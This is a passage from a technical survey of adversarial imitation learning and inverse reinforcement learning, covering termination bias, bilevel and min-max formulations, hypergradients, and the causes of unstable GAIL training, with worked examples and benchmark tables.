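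They fix this by including the absorbing state in the data and letting the discriminator assign it a reward. In the example, with discounted visits, the expert's route then receives about 70.0 and the detour 69.0. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, GAIL with its usual reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected version soon learned the task.

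Termination bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at one half on Hopper, a task in which the episode ends when a one-legged robot falls. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's return without seeing any demonstrations, only because it received a reward for every step it stayed up. Good scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that the learner has matched the expert's behaviour.

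AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) argues that this removes the bias. The paper assumes an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of $+R$ for each expert action and $-R$ for any other. Under GAIL's positive reward, a similar discriminator makes it worthwhile for the learner to loop forever whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618. Kostrikov and colleagues object that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so nearly all of AIRL's rewards are negative and the learner tries to end the episode. Both claims can be true, because the ideal discriminator rewards a learner that already knows many of the expert's actions.

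Learning a reward for the absorbing state has its own weakness when a task can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues used a room with four doors, where opening any door ends the episode but only the red one counts as success. Every door leads to the same absorbing state. With $\gamma=0.99$, that state accounts for nearly all the discounted visits, so the choice of door has little effect on the total reward. In their experiments on such tasks, the absorbing-state method converged to poor policies, and AIRL's form of reward did better.

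*DERAIL* tests for termination bias with two tasks that have identical states and actions. In both, the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns $+1$ in one task and $-1$ in the other, so an algorithm that always prolongs episodes, or always ends them early, does well on one task and badly on the other.

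## The bilevel and min-max structure the methods share

GAIL and AIRL pose different kinds of optimisation problem, because the policy and the discriminator have opposite objectives in GAIL but not in AIRL. This affects which gradient each side should follow and which convergence results apply.

### Two variables, one or two objectives

Let $x$ and $y$ be two variables, such as the weights of a reward and the weights of a policy. A *min-max problem* has a single objective $F$:

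$$\min_x\max_y F(x,y).$$

A *bilevel problem* has a separate objective for each level:

$$\min_x F\big(x,y^*(x)\big),\qquad y^*(x)=\arg\min_y G(x,y).$$

In the bilevel problem, the choice of $x$ accounts for how $y$ changes in response. A *general game* also has two objectives, but each player treats the other's choice as fixed. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair where $x$ minimises $F$ for that $y$, and $y$ minimises $G$ for that $x$. If $G=-F$, the game is zero-sum and the bilevel problem becomes a min-max problem.

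The bilevel problem and the game can have different solutions even with the same $F$ and $G$. Take $F=x^2+(y-1)^2$ and $G=(y-x)^2$, so that the best response is always $y=x$. In the bilevel problem, substituting this response into $F$ gives $x^2+(x-1)^2$, which has its minimum of $0.5$ at $x=\frac12$. In the game, the first player treats $y$ as fixed and chooses $x=0$, so the second chooses $y=0$ and $F=1$. The first player does worse in the game because it ignores its own influence on $y$.

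### Where each method belongs

| Method | Reward or discriminator step | Policy step | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | Raises the imitation gap | Lowers the imitation gap | Min-max |
| GAIL | Raises the classification objective | Lowers the same objective | Min-max |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | Raises the likelihood of the expert's actions | Raises return plus entropy | Bilevel |
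| AIRL | Raises the classification objective | Raises return under $f$ plus entropy | General game |

GAIL's policy step lowers the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the learner's behaviour, the only term in the classification objective that depends on the policy, so the policy and discriminator have opposite objectives. An entropy bonus preserves this min-max structure because it doesn't involve $D$ and can be included in the shared objective. If an implementation uses the reward $\log D$ instead of $-\log(1-D)$, the objectives are no longer opposites and the problem becomes a general-sum game.

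In AIRL, the policy step lowers the average of $\log(1-D)-\log D$, where $-\log D$ is an extra term, so Gleave and Toyer analyse the policy's and the discriminator's objectives separately. The obstacle example shows that the same change can improve both objectives, which could not happen in a min-max problem. Replacing the uniform learner with the one-sided learner lowers the reverse KL from 0.68 to 0.58, which improves the policy's objective. Twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises from 0.20 to 0.35, so a retrained discriminator also reaches a higher objective.

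### The hypergradient and its cost

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write the maximum-likelihood fit of a reward as a bilevel problem:

$$\max_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\big[J_{r_\theta}(\pi)+H(\pi)\big].$$

The reward weights $\theta$ don't appear directly in the outer objective. They affect it only by changing the policy.

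To differentiate such an objective, start from the fact that the gradient of the inner objective is zero at its solution: $\nabla_yG(x,y^*(x))=0$ for every $x$. Differentiating this equation shows how fast $y^*$ moves as $x$ changes, and the chain rule then gives the *hypergradient*,

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\nabla_xF-\nabla^2_{xy}G\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}G\big]^{-1}\nabla_yF.$$

The first term is the direct effect of $x$, and the second, the *implicit term*, is its effect through $y^*$. In the example above, the hypergradient is $2x+2(y-1)$ with $y=x$, which is zero at $x=\frac12$. The direct term alone is zero at $x=0$, the solution of the game.

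The implicit term takes a lot of computation because it contains the inverse of a Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives with respect to $y$. For a policy network with a million weights, that matrix has $10^{12}$ entries. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues note in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that iterative methods avoid storing the matrix, but may need to multiply the Hessian by a vector many times and can be sensitive to its conditioning. In reinforcement learning, the derivatives must also be estimated from sampled trajectories, which makes them noisy.

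Standard bilevel methods also face a theoretical difficulty, because they assume that the inner problem is strongly convex or has a similar property, and reinforcement learning is non-convex even with an entropy bonus. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) avoids this assumption for finite sets of states and actions by differentiating the soft value recursion. The recursion has exactly one solution for each reward, and that solution varies smoothly with the reward.

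Sevriukov and colleagues keep the implicit term but replace the Hessian. They prove that at an exact inner optimum, if the policy class is rich enough, the Hessian is proportional to the policy's *Fisher information matrix*. This matrix averages products of the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, so computing it requires only first derivatives. Using a compressed version avoids storing the full matrix. On two small control problems, the resulting policies were competitive with those of Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, which does not compute an implicit term.

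### Why inverse reinforcement learning usually escapes the implicit term

The two-action example is small enough to write out as a bilevel problem. Let $\Delta=r(A)-r(B)$ be the outer variable, and let the policy's only parameter be its log-odds $z$ of picking A. The inner problem maximises expected reward plus entropy, and its solution is $z=\Delta$, so the learner picks A with probability

$$p=\frac1{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

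This is the logistic function. The outer objective is $L=0.8\log p+0.2\log(1-p)$.

Written as a loss to minimise, the inner objective has second derivative $p(1-p)$ with respect to $z$ at the solution, and mixed derivative $-p(1-p)$ with respect to $z$ and $\Delta$. In the hypergradient, one divides the other and they cancel up to sign. What remains is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta}=0.8-p,$$

the expert's frequency of A minus the learner's.

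The same cancellation happens in longer tasks. As shown earlier, most of the soft values in the likelihood cancel, which leaves

$$L(\theta)=J_{r_\theta}(\pi_E)-\mathbb E\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The second term is the maximum value of the inner problem, $\max_\pi[J_{r_\theta}(\pi)+H(\pi)]$. Changing $\theta$ affects this maximum directly, through the reward, and indirectly, through the optimal policy. The indirect effect is zero because, to first order, small changes to an optimal policy don't change the value it attains. Economists call this the *envelope theorem*, and its version for min-max problems is *Danskin's theorem*. The derivative of the second term is therefore the average reward gradient along the learner's trajectories, with the policy held fixed. Subtracting this from the expert's average reward gradient gives the gradient from earlier, with no implicit term.

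Without the entropy term, the maximum in the two-action example would have a kink at $\Delta=0$, where the best policy jumps from "always B" to "always A".

This bilevel problem is thus also a min-max problem, $\max_\theta\min_\pi[J_{r_\theta}(\pi_E)-J_{r_\theta}(\pi)-H(\pi)]$. In the two-action example, the second derivative of the outer objective $L$ is $-p(1-p)$, which is never below $-\frac14$, so gradient ascent on $\Delta$ with any step size up to 4 never overshoots. With a step size of 1, $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 in its first three steps, and continues towards $\ln4\approx1.39$.

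### When the simple gradient fails

The soft values cancel only if the next states in the data follow the inner problem's transition probabilities. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble, which ends the episode, or accept it and land in a good state $G$ or a bad state $B$ with equal probability. All rewards are undiscounted and start at zero, and in the only demonstration the expert accepts and lands in $G$.

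| Gradient for the reward of | $G$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the expert's action | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert minus learner | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The likelihood gradient raises both rewards equally, because the expert's choice doesn't show which outcome it preferred. The simple gradient treats the outcome that happened by chance as though the expert had chosen it. The two gradients match once the demonstrations contain both outcomes equally often.

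A learned model of the environment causes a similar mismatch. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, study learners that can't act in the real environment and must plan with estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$. The likelihood then has an additional term,

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho_{\pi_E}}\Big[\sum_{s'}V_\theta(s')\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

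where $\rho_{\pi_E}$ sums to 1. Because $V_\theta$ depends on the reward weights, this term affects the gradient. Their algorithm leaves it out, and they prove that the resulting error in the likelihood is small if $\hat P$ is accurate for the state-action pairs that the expert visits. The model can be wrong elsewhere without affecting this bound.

They also add a penalty to the inner problem wherever the model is uncertain. This penalty doesn't depend on $\theta$ and acts like a fixed addition to the reward, so the gradient keeps its simple form. It would lose that form if the inner problem also penalised the size of the policy network's weights, or if the network were too small to represent the soft-optimal policy, because $\log\pi_\theta$ would no longer equal $Q_\theta-V_\theta$.

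Changing the outer loss also brings back the implicit term. If the two-action learner minimised $(p-0.8)^2$ instead of maximising the likelihood, the derivative would be $2(p-0.8)\,p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$, which measures how strongly the policy responds to the reward, does not cancel. A learner that picks A 99.9% of the time would have a derivative of 0.0004, compared with 0.199 for the negative log-likelihood, so training would barely correct it.

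For a general loss $\ell(\tau)$, averaged over the trajectories of the soft-optimal policy, Yang and colleagues show that the hypergradient is

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla\ell(\tau)\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\ell(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

when entropy has a weight of 1. The second term weights each trajectory's loss by the effect of the reward on that trajectory's probability. It needs no Hessian, but estimating the gradients of $Q$ and $V$ takes extra trajectories from the states visited.

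They tested this on learning rewards from pairwise preferences between recordings of gameplay. On the Atari game BeamRider, their method scored about 8,460 on average over five runs, while a method that alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy scored 6,125. But their reward model predicted the preferences correctly only about 54% of the time, compared with 85% for the alternating method. A reward can therefore be useful for training a policy even if it predicts the preferences it was learned from poorly.

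### A single-loop algorithm for maximum likelihood

Zeng and colleagues use the simple gradient without solving the inner problem first. They formally prove the duality described earlier between maximum likelihood and maximum causal entropy for linear rewards. With such rewards $L$ is concave, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum. This guarantee does not hold for neural-network rewards.

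Each iteration of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the soft action values $Q$ of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, subtract the learner's total from the expert's, and move $\theta$ a small step in that direction.

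The policy in step 3 has improved only once since the reward last changed, so the gradient in step 4 is biased. The envelope theorem doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the soft-optimal learner would pick A 80% of the time, but the current learner picks it 70% of the time. The current learner's return plus entropy is only 0.028 below the maximum, but the gradient computed from it is off by 0.1.

The convergence proof tracks the largest error $e_k$ in the current policy's $Q$, compared with the soft-optimal $Q$ for the same reward. This error satisfies

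$$e_k\le\gamma e_{k-1}+2L_q\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L_q$ limits how fast $Q$ can change with the reward weights. Each policy update shrinks the old error by a factor of $\gamma$, and each reward update adds new error in proportion to its size. If all reward updates have the same size, the errors can accumulate to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the contribution of a single update, or 100 times when $\gamma=0.99$.

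The remedy is *two-timescale* updating, in which the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. In the two-action example, suppose each policy update moves the log-odds only a tenth of the way to their best value. With a reward step of 1, the reward difference climbs from 0 to 2.27, well past $\ln4$, and the learner's probability of picking A peaks at 86% before both settle back. With a reward step of 0.1, the difference rises to $\ln4$ without overshooting. In other games, slower reward updates may not prevent cycling.

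For a run of $K$ iterations, Zeng and colleagues set the reward's step size in proportion to $K^{-\sigma}$. They bound the average squared length of the gradient by terms of order $K^{-\sigma}$ and $K^{\sigma-1}$. Larger steps leave the policy further behind the changing reward, while smaller steps slow the reward's progress. Setting $\sigma=\frac12$ balances these effects by making both terms of order $K^{-1/2}$. Bringing the average below $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many.

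This guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, which may not be the best reward if the reward is a neural network. The guarantee also assumes that step 1 computes $Q$ exactly, and its constants grow with the number of states and actions. The experiments fall outside these assumptions. In place of steps 1 and 2, they used ten episodes of soft actor-critic training per reward update, with a step size of 0.003 for the policy network and 0.0001 for the reward network.

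The table gives average returns over six runs with one expert trajectory. The comparison method *f-IRL* learns a state-only reward by minimising a divergence between the states that the expert and the learner visit.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state-only reward | Maximum likelihood, state-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2816 | 3075 | 3090 | 3122 | 3593 |
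| HalfCheetah | −2 | 3302 | 4376 | 4473 | 4087 | 5098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1113 | 4464 | 4380 | 4505 | 5344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1154 | 4572 | 4675 | 4984 | 5926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3016 | 5244 | 5390 | 5241 | 5351 |

Maximum likelihood clearly outperformed GAIL, but most of its leads over f-IRL were within the variation between runs. With ten trajectories, f-IRL was ahead of both versions on Hopper and Humanoid. The experiments don't include a nested version of the algorithm, so they don't show what the single loop saves in computation or loses in accuracy.

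In a transfer test, new agents controlled an ant with two disabled legs, using rewards learned from a healthy one. They scored 187.7 with the maximum-likelihood reward, 156.5 with the f-IRL reward and 320.2 with the true reward. AIRL's listed score of 130.3 is identical to the average that Fu and colleagues published in 2017, so it seems to come from their paper. If so, it is a poor basis for comparison, because they used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

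### Problems where the bilevel structure remains

In *interactive* inverse reinforcement learning, the learner acts alongside the expert instead of studying recordings. A robot might open doors for a person crossing a maze while working out where that person wants to go. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the two to have goals that are neither identical nor opposite. The inner problem fits the expert's reward to the two agents' interactions by maximum likelihood. The outer problem adjusts the learner's behaviour to maximise the learner's own return. Since this return differs from the inner likelihood, the implicit term doesn't cancel, and it contains the Hessian of the inner fit.

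They estimate this Hessian by random perturbation. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the inner loss. The method draws a random vector $u$, changes all the parameters at once by $+cu$ and then by $-cu$, and estimates the derivative of $g_j$ with respect to $\theta_i$ as

$$\frac{g_j(\theta+cu)-g_j(\theta-cu)}{2c\,u_i}.$$

Each perturbed set of parameters requires a run of multi-agent reinforcement learning to find the corresponding policies. With 100 parameters, perturbing them one at a time would take 200 runs, while perturbing them all together takes two. Mao and colleagues prove that the computation needed for each hypergradient then grows in proportion to trajectory length instead of its square, and that the average squared hypergradient falls as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ outer iterations.

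The proof relies on a strongly convex inner loss, which neural-network rewards don't generally provide. A Hessian estimated from a single perturbation also has no inverse if there is more than one parameter, because its rows are all multiples of one another. The method therefore needs to average several perturbations or correct the estimate in some other way.

In a simulated navigation task with a robot and a person, the bilevel method gave the robot an average return of $-21.1$, close to the $-20.2$ of agents trained on the true rewards. A method that assumed shared goals reached $-54.2$, and ordinary maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning reached $-101.5$. In a cooperative StarCraft task, where the goals were shared, the method that assumed shared goals did as well as the bilevel method.

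*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) considers a *leader* who sets the rules of an environment and a *follower* who learns to act in it. The leader has its own objective and sees only the follower's behaviour. To compute the hypergradient, it must know how changing the rules would alter the follower's choices, which depends on the follower's soft values. Reward shaping changes those values without changing the behaviour, so it can bias the hypergradient even if the inferred reward explains the follower's behaviour perfectly.

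The example with two end states shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the leader controls the probability that action $a$ leads to $s_1$, worth 0, instead of $s_2$, worth 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of $a$ falls by 0.9 per unit increase in this probability. Under the shaped reward with a potential of $-10$ at $s_1$, the soft value of $s_1$ is 10, so the leader would calculate that the value of $a$ rises by 8.1 per unit increase. It would expect the follower to choose $a$ more often, but the follower would actually choose it less often.

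Kusaka and colleagues remove this ambiguity by combining observations from different versions of the environment, which the leader produces anyway as it updates the rules. For linear rewards and sufficiently varied rules, they prove that the combined estimate recovers the follower's reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the hypergradient. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one given the follower's reward.

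## Why training cycles, drifts or stalls

Alternating small updates to the discriminator and the policy can give erratic results, as Luo, Pearce and colleagues show in *C-GAIL* (2024). They trained simulated robots with GAIL-DAC, a version of GAIL that uses the stored data and absorbing states of *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. On Walker, the return swung throughout training, and on Reacher, the return kept spiking after it had matched the expert's. Several mechanisms can produce such curves, and they need different remedies.

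### Rotation around the solution

In the two-action example, let the learner pick A with probability $p$, and let the reward have a single adjustable number $w$, paid for picking A. The imitation gap is $w(0.8-p)$. Training changes $w$ to raise the gap and $p$ to lower it, and the solution is $p=0.8$, $w=0$. Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 are

$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,(0.8-p),\qquad p\leftarrow p+0.1\,w.$$

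If the learner picks A too rarely, $w$ grows and $p$ rises. But $w$ is at its largest just when $p$ reaches 0.8, so $p$ overshoots, and only then does $w$ start to fall. The pair $(p,w)$ circles the solution, taking about 63 steps per lap. It also moves outwards. With $e=p-0.8$, the squared distance from the solution after one step is

$$(w-0.1e)^2+(e+0.1w)^2=1.01\,(w^2+e^2),$$

so each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$. An error of 0.1 grows to about 0.16 in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but never stop it. If the policy step uses the updated $w$, as in GAIL, the pair stays on a closed loop and neither approaches the solution nor leaves it.

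A penalty on $w$ stops the cycling. If the reward step maximises $w(0.8-p)-0.25w^2$ instead, the penalty keeps pulling $w$ towards zero, so $w$ is closer to zero when $p$ reaches 0.8. From the same start, $p$ is within about 0.013 of 0.8 after 100 steps. The penalty doesn't move the solution, because it vanishes at $w=0$. *Understanding and Stabilizing GANs' Training Dynamics using Control Theory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives the same remedy for GANs, as a penalty on the squared output of the discriminator.

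Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, prove that a GAN can cycle instead of converging. In their Dirac-GAN, all the data sit at zero, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator outputs $\psi x$. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, so the parameters circle the origin. Simultaneous steps move outwards from any starting point, while alternating steps cycled stably in their simulations. Two-timescale updates did not help. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) finds the same circling with a newer loss that compares real and generated samples in pairs.

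GAIL's discriminator has some built-in damping. In the two-action example, once the learner matches the expert, any discriminator that favours A loses more on the learner's choices of A than it gains on the expert's, so training pulls it back to one half. The Dirac-GAN lacks this pull because the discriminator's slope does not affect how it classifies a point at zero. Mescheder and colleagues conclude that this kind of instability arises when the data lie on a thin surface inside a larger space. A robot controller that always takes the same action in a given state produces such data, so GAIL may lack damping on such tasks. Adding noise to the samples or penalising the discriminator for having a non-zero gradient restores convergence near the solution.

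Too little damping can be nearly as bad as none. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) identifies strong rotation as a separate cause of poor convergence, because it requires small steps. With a penalty of $cw^2$ in the two-action example, steps must be smaller than $2c$. Setting $c = 0.25$ allows any step below 0.5, but $c = 0.005$ would need steps below 0.01.

### Convexity lost in the network weights

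GAIL's problem is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the network weights that training adjusts. Suppose the learner makes the A/B choice twice, with the same $p$ each time, and receives $w$ only if it picks A both times. The gap is $w(0.64-p^2)$, which is linear in the frequency $p^2$ but, for positive $w$, concave in $p$. Its slope at $p=0$ is zero whatever the value of $w$, so a learner that almost never picks A gets almost no gradient, and training stalls.

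Without convexity there may be no saddle point to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example

$$\min_{x\in[0,1]}\;\max_{y\in[0,1]}\;(x-y)^2.$$

For any $x$, the best choice of $y$ is the endpoint farther from $x$, but $x$ then does best by moving to that endpoint too, so at least one side can always gain by moving. Deciding whether even an approximate solution exists is NP-hard in general.

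A weaker goal is a *local* min-max point, where neither side can gain much by a small move. Approximate local points always exist if the objective is smooth and the search region is bounded. Finding one is *PPAD-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for problems in which one side's choice restricts the other's. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem is still PPAD-hard when the two sides have separate constraints, as they usually do in adversarial training, where each network has its own weights and limits.

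Minimisation is much easier than min-max optimisation, even without convexity. For a function with values between $-1$ and $1$, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Daskalakis and colleagues show that, with joint constraints, any min-max method that relies on function values and gradients can need exponentially many queries. In minimisation, each small step lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress and the method cannot cycle. Bernasconi and Castiglioni explain that gradient descent-ascent has no comparable quantity.

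These are worst-case results. The hard functions in the proofs encode logic circuits, and imitation problems have structure that those functions lack, including convexity in the occupancy measure. The theorems rule out a method that solves every smooth min-max problem efficiently, unless all problems in PPAD can be solved efficiently, but they don't imply that training will fail on a particular robot.

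### A reward that changes while the policy learns

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the long-run reward from each state or action. In adversarial imitation, each discriminator update changes the reward and leaves the critic out of date. With $\gamma=0.99$, a shift of 0.1 in the reward for every state-action pair changes the correct values by 10. Each round of updates multiplies the critic's error by $\gamma$, as in Zeng and colleagues' single-loop algorithm, so halving the error takes about 69 rounds, and the discriminator will have changed again by then.

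Adversarial training can quickly damage a policy that starts out good. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained policies by behavioural cloning before switching to adversarial training. The policies usually got worse quickly after the switch, because their first updates came from a critic and a discriminator with random weights. In most environments, the pretraining helped very little overall. The original GAIL paper had suggested this initialisation to save simulator time, and it might still work if the critic and discriminator were trained before the policy was updated.

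Slowing the discriminator too much can leave it behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on training language models with a learned reward, warns that this can happen with one discriminator update per policy step, making the reward noisy and easy to exploit. Its method takes several discriminator steps per policy update and trains on stored examples from earlier rounds. The right ratio of discriminator to policy updates therefore depends on which network is lagging.

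Another option is to limit how much the reward changes in each update. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, bound this change so that the likelihood of the expert's actions cannot fall. Their guarantee assumes an exactly optimal policy for each reward, and their practical algorithm uses adaptive step sizes instead of the theoretical bound.

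### Overconfident discriminators

A discriminator that memorises a few demonstrations can distinguish them from anything the learner does. Its output is then close to 0 or 1, where the usual reward functions behave very differently from one another.

| $D$ | GAIL: $-\log(1-D)$ | AIRL: $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.60 | 0.046 |
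| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 | −455 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 | −6,900 |

Early in training, nearly all the learner's pairs belong in the top rows, where GAIL's rewards are almost equal, so the policy gets little guidance. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* also warns that perfect discrimination leaves the agent with a nearly constant reward. AIRL's rewards for the top two rows still differ by 2.3.

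The values in the bottom rows of the table cause spikes in the reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that overconfident discriminators often give near-certain scores to poor transitions early in training, and that the resulting huge rewards destabilise the policy. The survey describes a method that clips the outliers. Orsini and colleagues found that clipping brought only small gains for GAIL's reward but helped FAIRL's significantly, as the last column of the table would suggest.

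It is hard to say which reward is best. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, trained GAIL with eight reward functions on six control tasks. GAIL's usual reward reached at least 91% of the expert's return on every task. AIRL's reward scored about zero on Hopper, Walker and Ant, where good behaviour keeps the episode going. Termination bias explains much of this, but a reward of $e^D$, which is always positive, also failed on Ant. Wang attributes that failure to $e^D$ giving a reward of at least 1 even for obviously wrong behaviour. A reward of $D$ itself worked as well as GAIL's usual reward and can never spike.

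Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, automated the search for reward functions by having a language model write candidates as code and recombine the better ones. They scored each candidate by the distance between the expert's behaviour and that of a policy trained with that candidate. The search used a single small video game, but the best reward function it found outperformed the GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL rewards on other games and on simulated robots, averaged over 16 runs. This function need not correspond to any divergence, so there is no convergence theory for it.

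The more common remedy is to restrain the discriminator. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) found that the versions of GAIL they studied, which reuse old data, learned nothing unless the reward was *Lipschitz*. A Lipschitz reward can change only at a limited rate between nearby state-action pairs, and they enforced this limit with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. They also showed that without the limit, small variations in the reward can compound over time into very large variations in the critic's values.

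### The entropy term moves the solution

Even with perfect training, GAIL's optimum shifts when the entropy weight $\lambda$ is positive. In the two-action example, it satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{0.8+p}-\log\frac{1-p}{1.2-p}+\lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p}=0.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the solution is $p=0.8$. At $\lambda=0.1$ it is about 0.76, and at $\lambda=1$, the value in GAIL's theorem, about 0.61. At $\lambda=0.1$ the discriminator settles at 0.51 for A and 0.45 for B, rather than one half for both, and the difference in reward exactly offsets the entropy term's pull towards $p=0.5$. A training curve would level off short of the expert without oscillating.

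Luo and colleagues build on this shift to make a stronger claim, that GAIL cannot converge to the expert even with unlimited data and network capacity. They model training with differential equations for the discriminator and the policy, and define the desired state as $D=\frac12$ and $\pi=\pi_E$. The system can settle there only if both rates of change are zero, and they argue that the policy's rate is not.

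Luo and colleagues' appendix shows that the effect vanishes at $\lambda=0$. The original GAIL experiments used $\lambda=0$ on every task except Reacher, and the weight of 0.001 used there would move the two-action optimum only to 0.7996. Luo and colleagues reply that the entropy term is essential for exploration and prevents overfitting. But their argument establishes a bias in where training ends up, which is a different problem from the oscillation that motivates their paper.

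The proof also averages an action's log-probability over all actions, but the value of each action should include its own log-probability. In a task with one decision, this averaging makes the term disappear, so the formula would make the 80/20 expert an equilibrium for any $\lambda$. Restoring the term makes the conclusion hold for most experts when $\lambda$ is positive.

The simplified "one-step" equations, on which the paper bases its remedy, omit the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. At the desired state, they make each action's probability change at the rate

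$$p(s)\big[\log2-\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\lambda\big],$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the state. At $\lambda=0$ every action would become more likely at once, which is impossible. Subtracting the average rate over actions restores the constraint, and the drift at $\lambda=0$ disappears.

### The C-GAIL controller

C-GAIL adds a *controller*, an extra term that steers a system towards a chosen state. One part adds $-k(D-\frac12)$ to the discriminator's rate of change, and another cancels the policy's remaining drift. Luo and colleagues prove that the one-step system then converges if it starts close enough to the desired state and the settings meet certain conditions.

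The part of the controller that acts on the policy contains $\pi_E$, which the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm therefore drops that part and keeps only a penalty of $\frac k2(D-\frac12)^2$ in the discriminator's objective, averaged over both datasets. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

With $\lambda=0.1$, the practical version makes the entropy bias worse in the two-action example. The penalty shrinks the differences in reward, so the entropy bonus has more influence. The optimum moves from 0.76 to about 0.75 at $k=1$ and about 0.69 at $k=10$, and the paper tests both strengths.

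The controller still helped in practice. The table shows results with four demonstrations and five random seeds. The last two columns give the number of training iterations, in millions, needed to reach 95% of the maximum return.

| Task | GAIL-DAC return | Return with controller | GAIL-DAC, to 95% | With controller, to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5098 ± 63 | 5102 ± 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
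| Hopper | 3521 ± 37 | 3586 ± 9 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Walker | 4559 ± 303 | 5913 ± 147 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Ant | 3268 ± 1301 | 4239 ± 43 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The controller also cut the final distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions by more than half. These gains more likely came from damping the rotation than from correcting an entropy bias. The penalty closely resembles the one Xu and colleagues use for GANs, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* trains its policy with TD3, which has no entropy term.

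Adding the controller to plain GAIL raised the average return and reduced its spread on all five robot tasks. But behavioural cloning matched or beat the controlled version's average on four of them, so these tasks were not a hard test of imitation. On Atari, the controller improved the score in four of five games and slightly lowered it in the fifth, Seaquest. The largest relative change was in Q\*bert, where the score rose from $-7$ to 429.

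### Half a million training runs

Most papers change one component and keep the rest fixed, which can mislead if the components interact. Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices at once and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five tasks used simulated walking or running robots. In the other five, a five-fingered hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail, with the door and hammer tasks each appearing once with artificial and once with human demonstrations. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of performance over random settings of the other choices, roughly what an engineer could expect from trying 13 settings and keeping the best.

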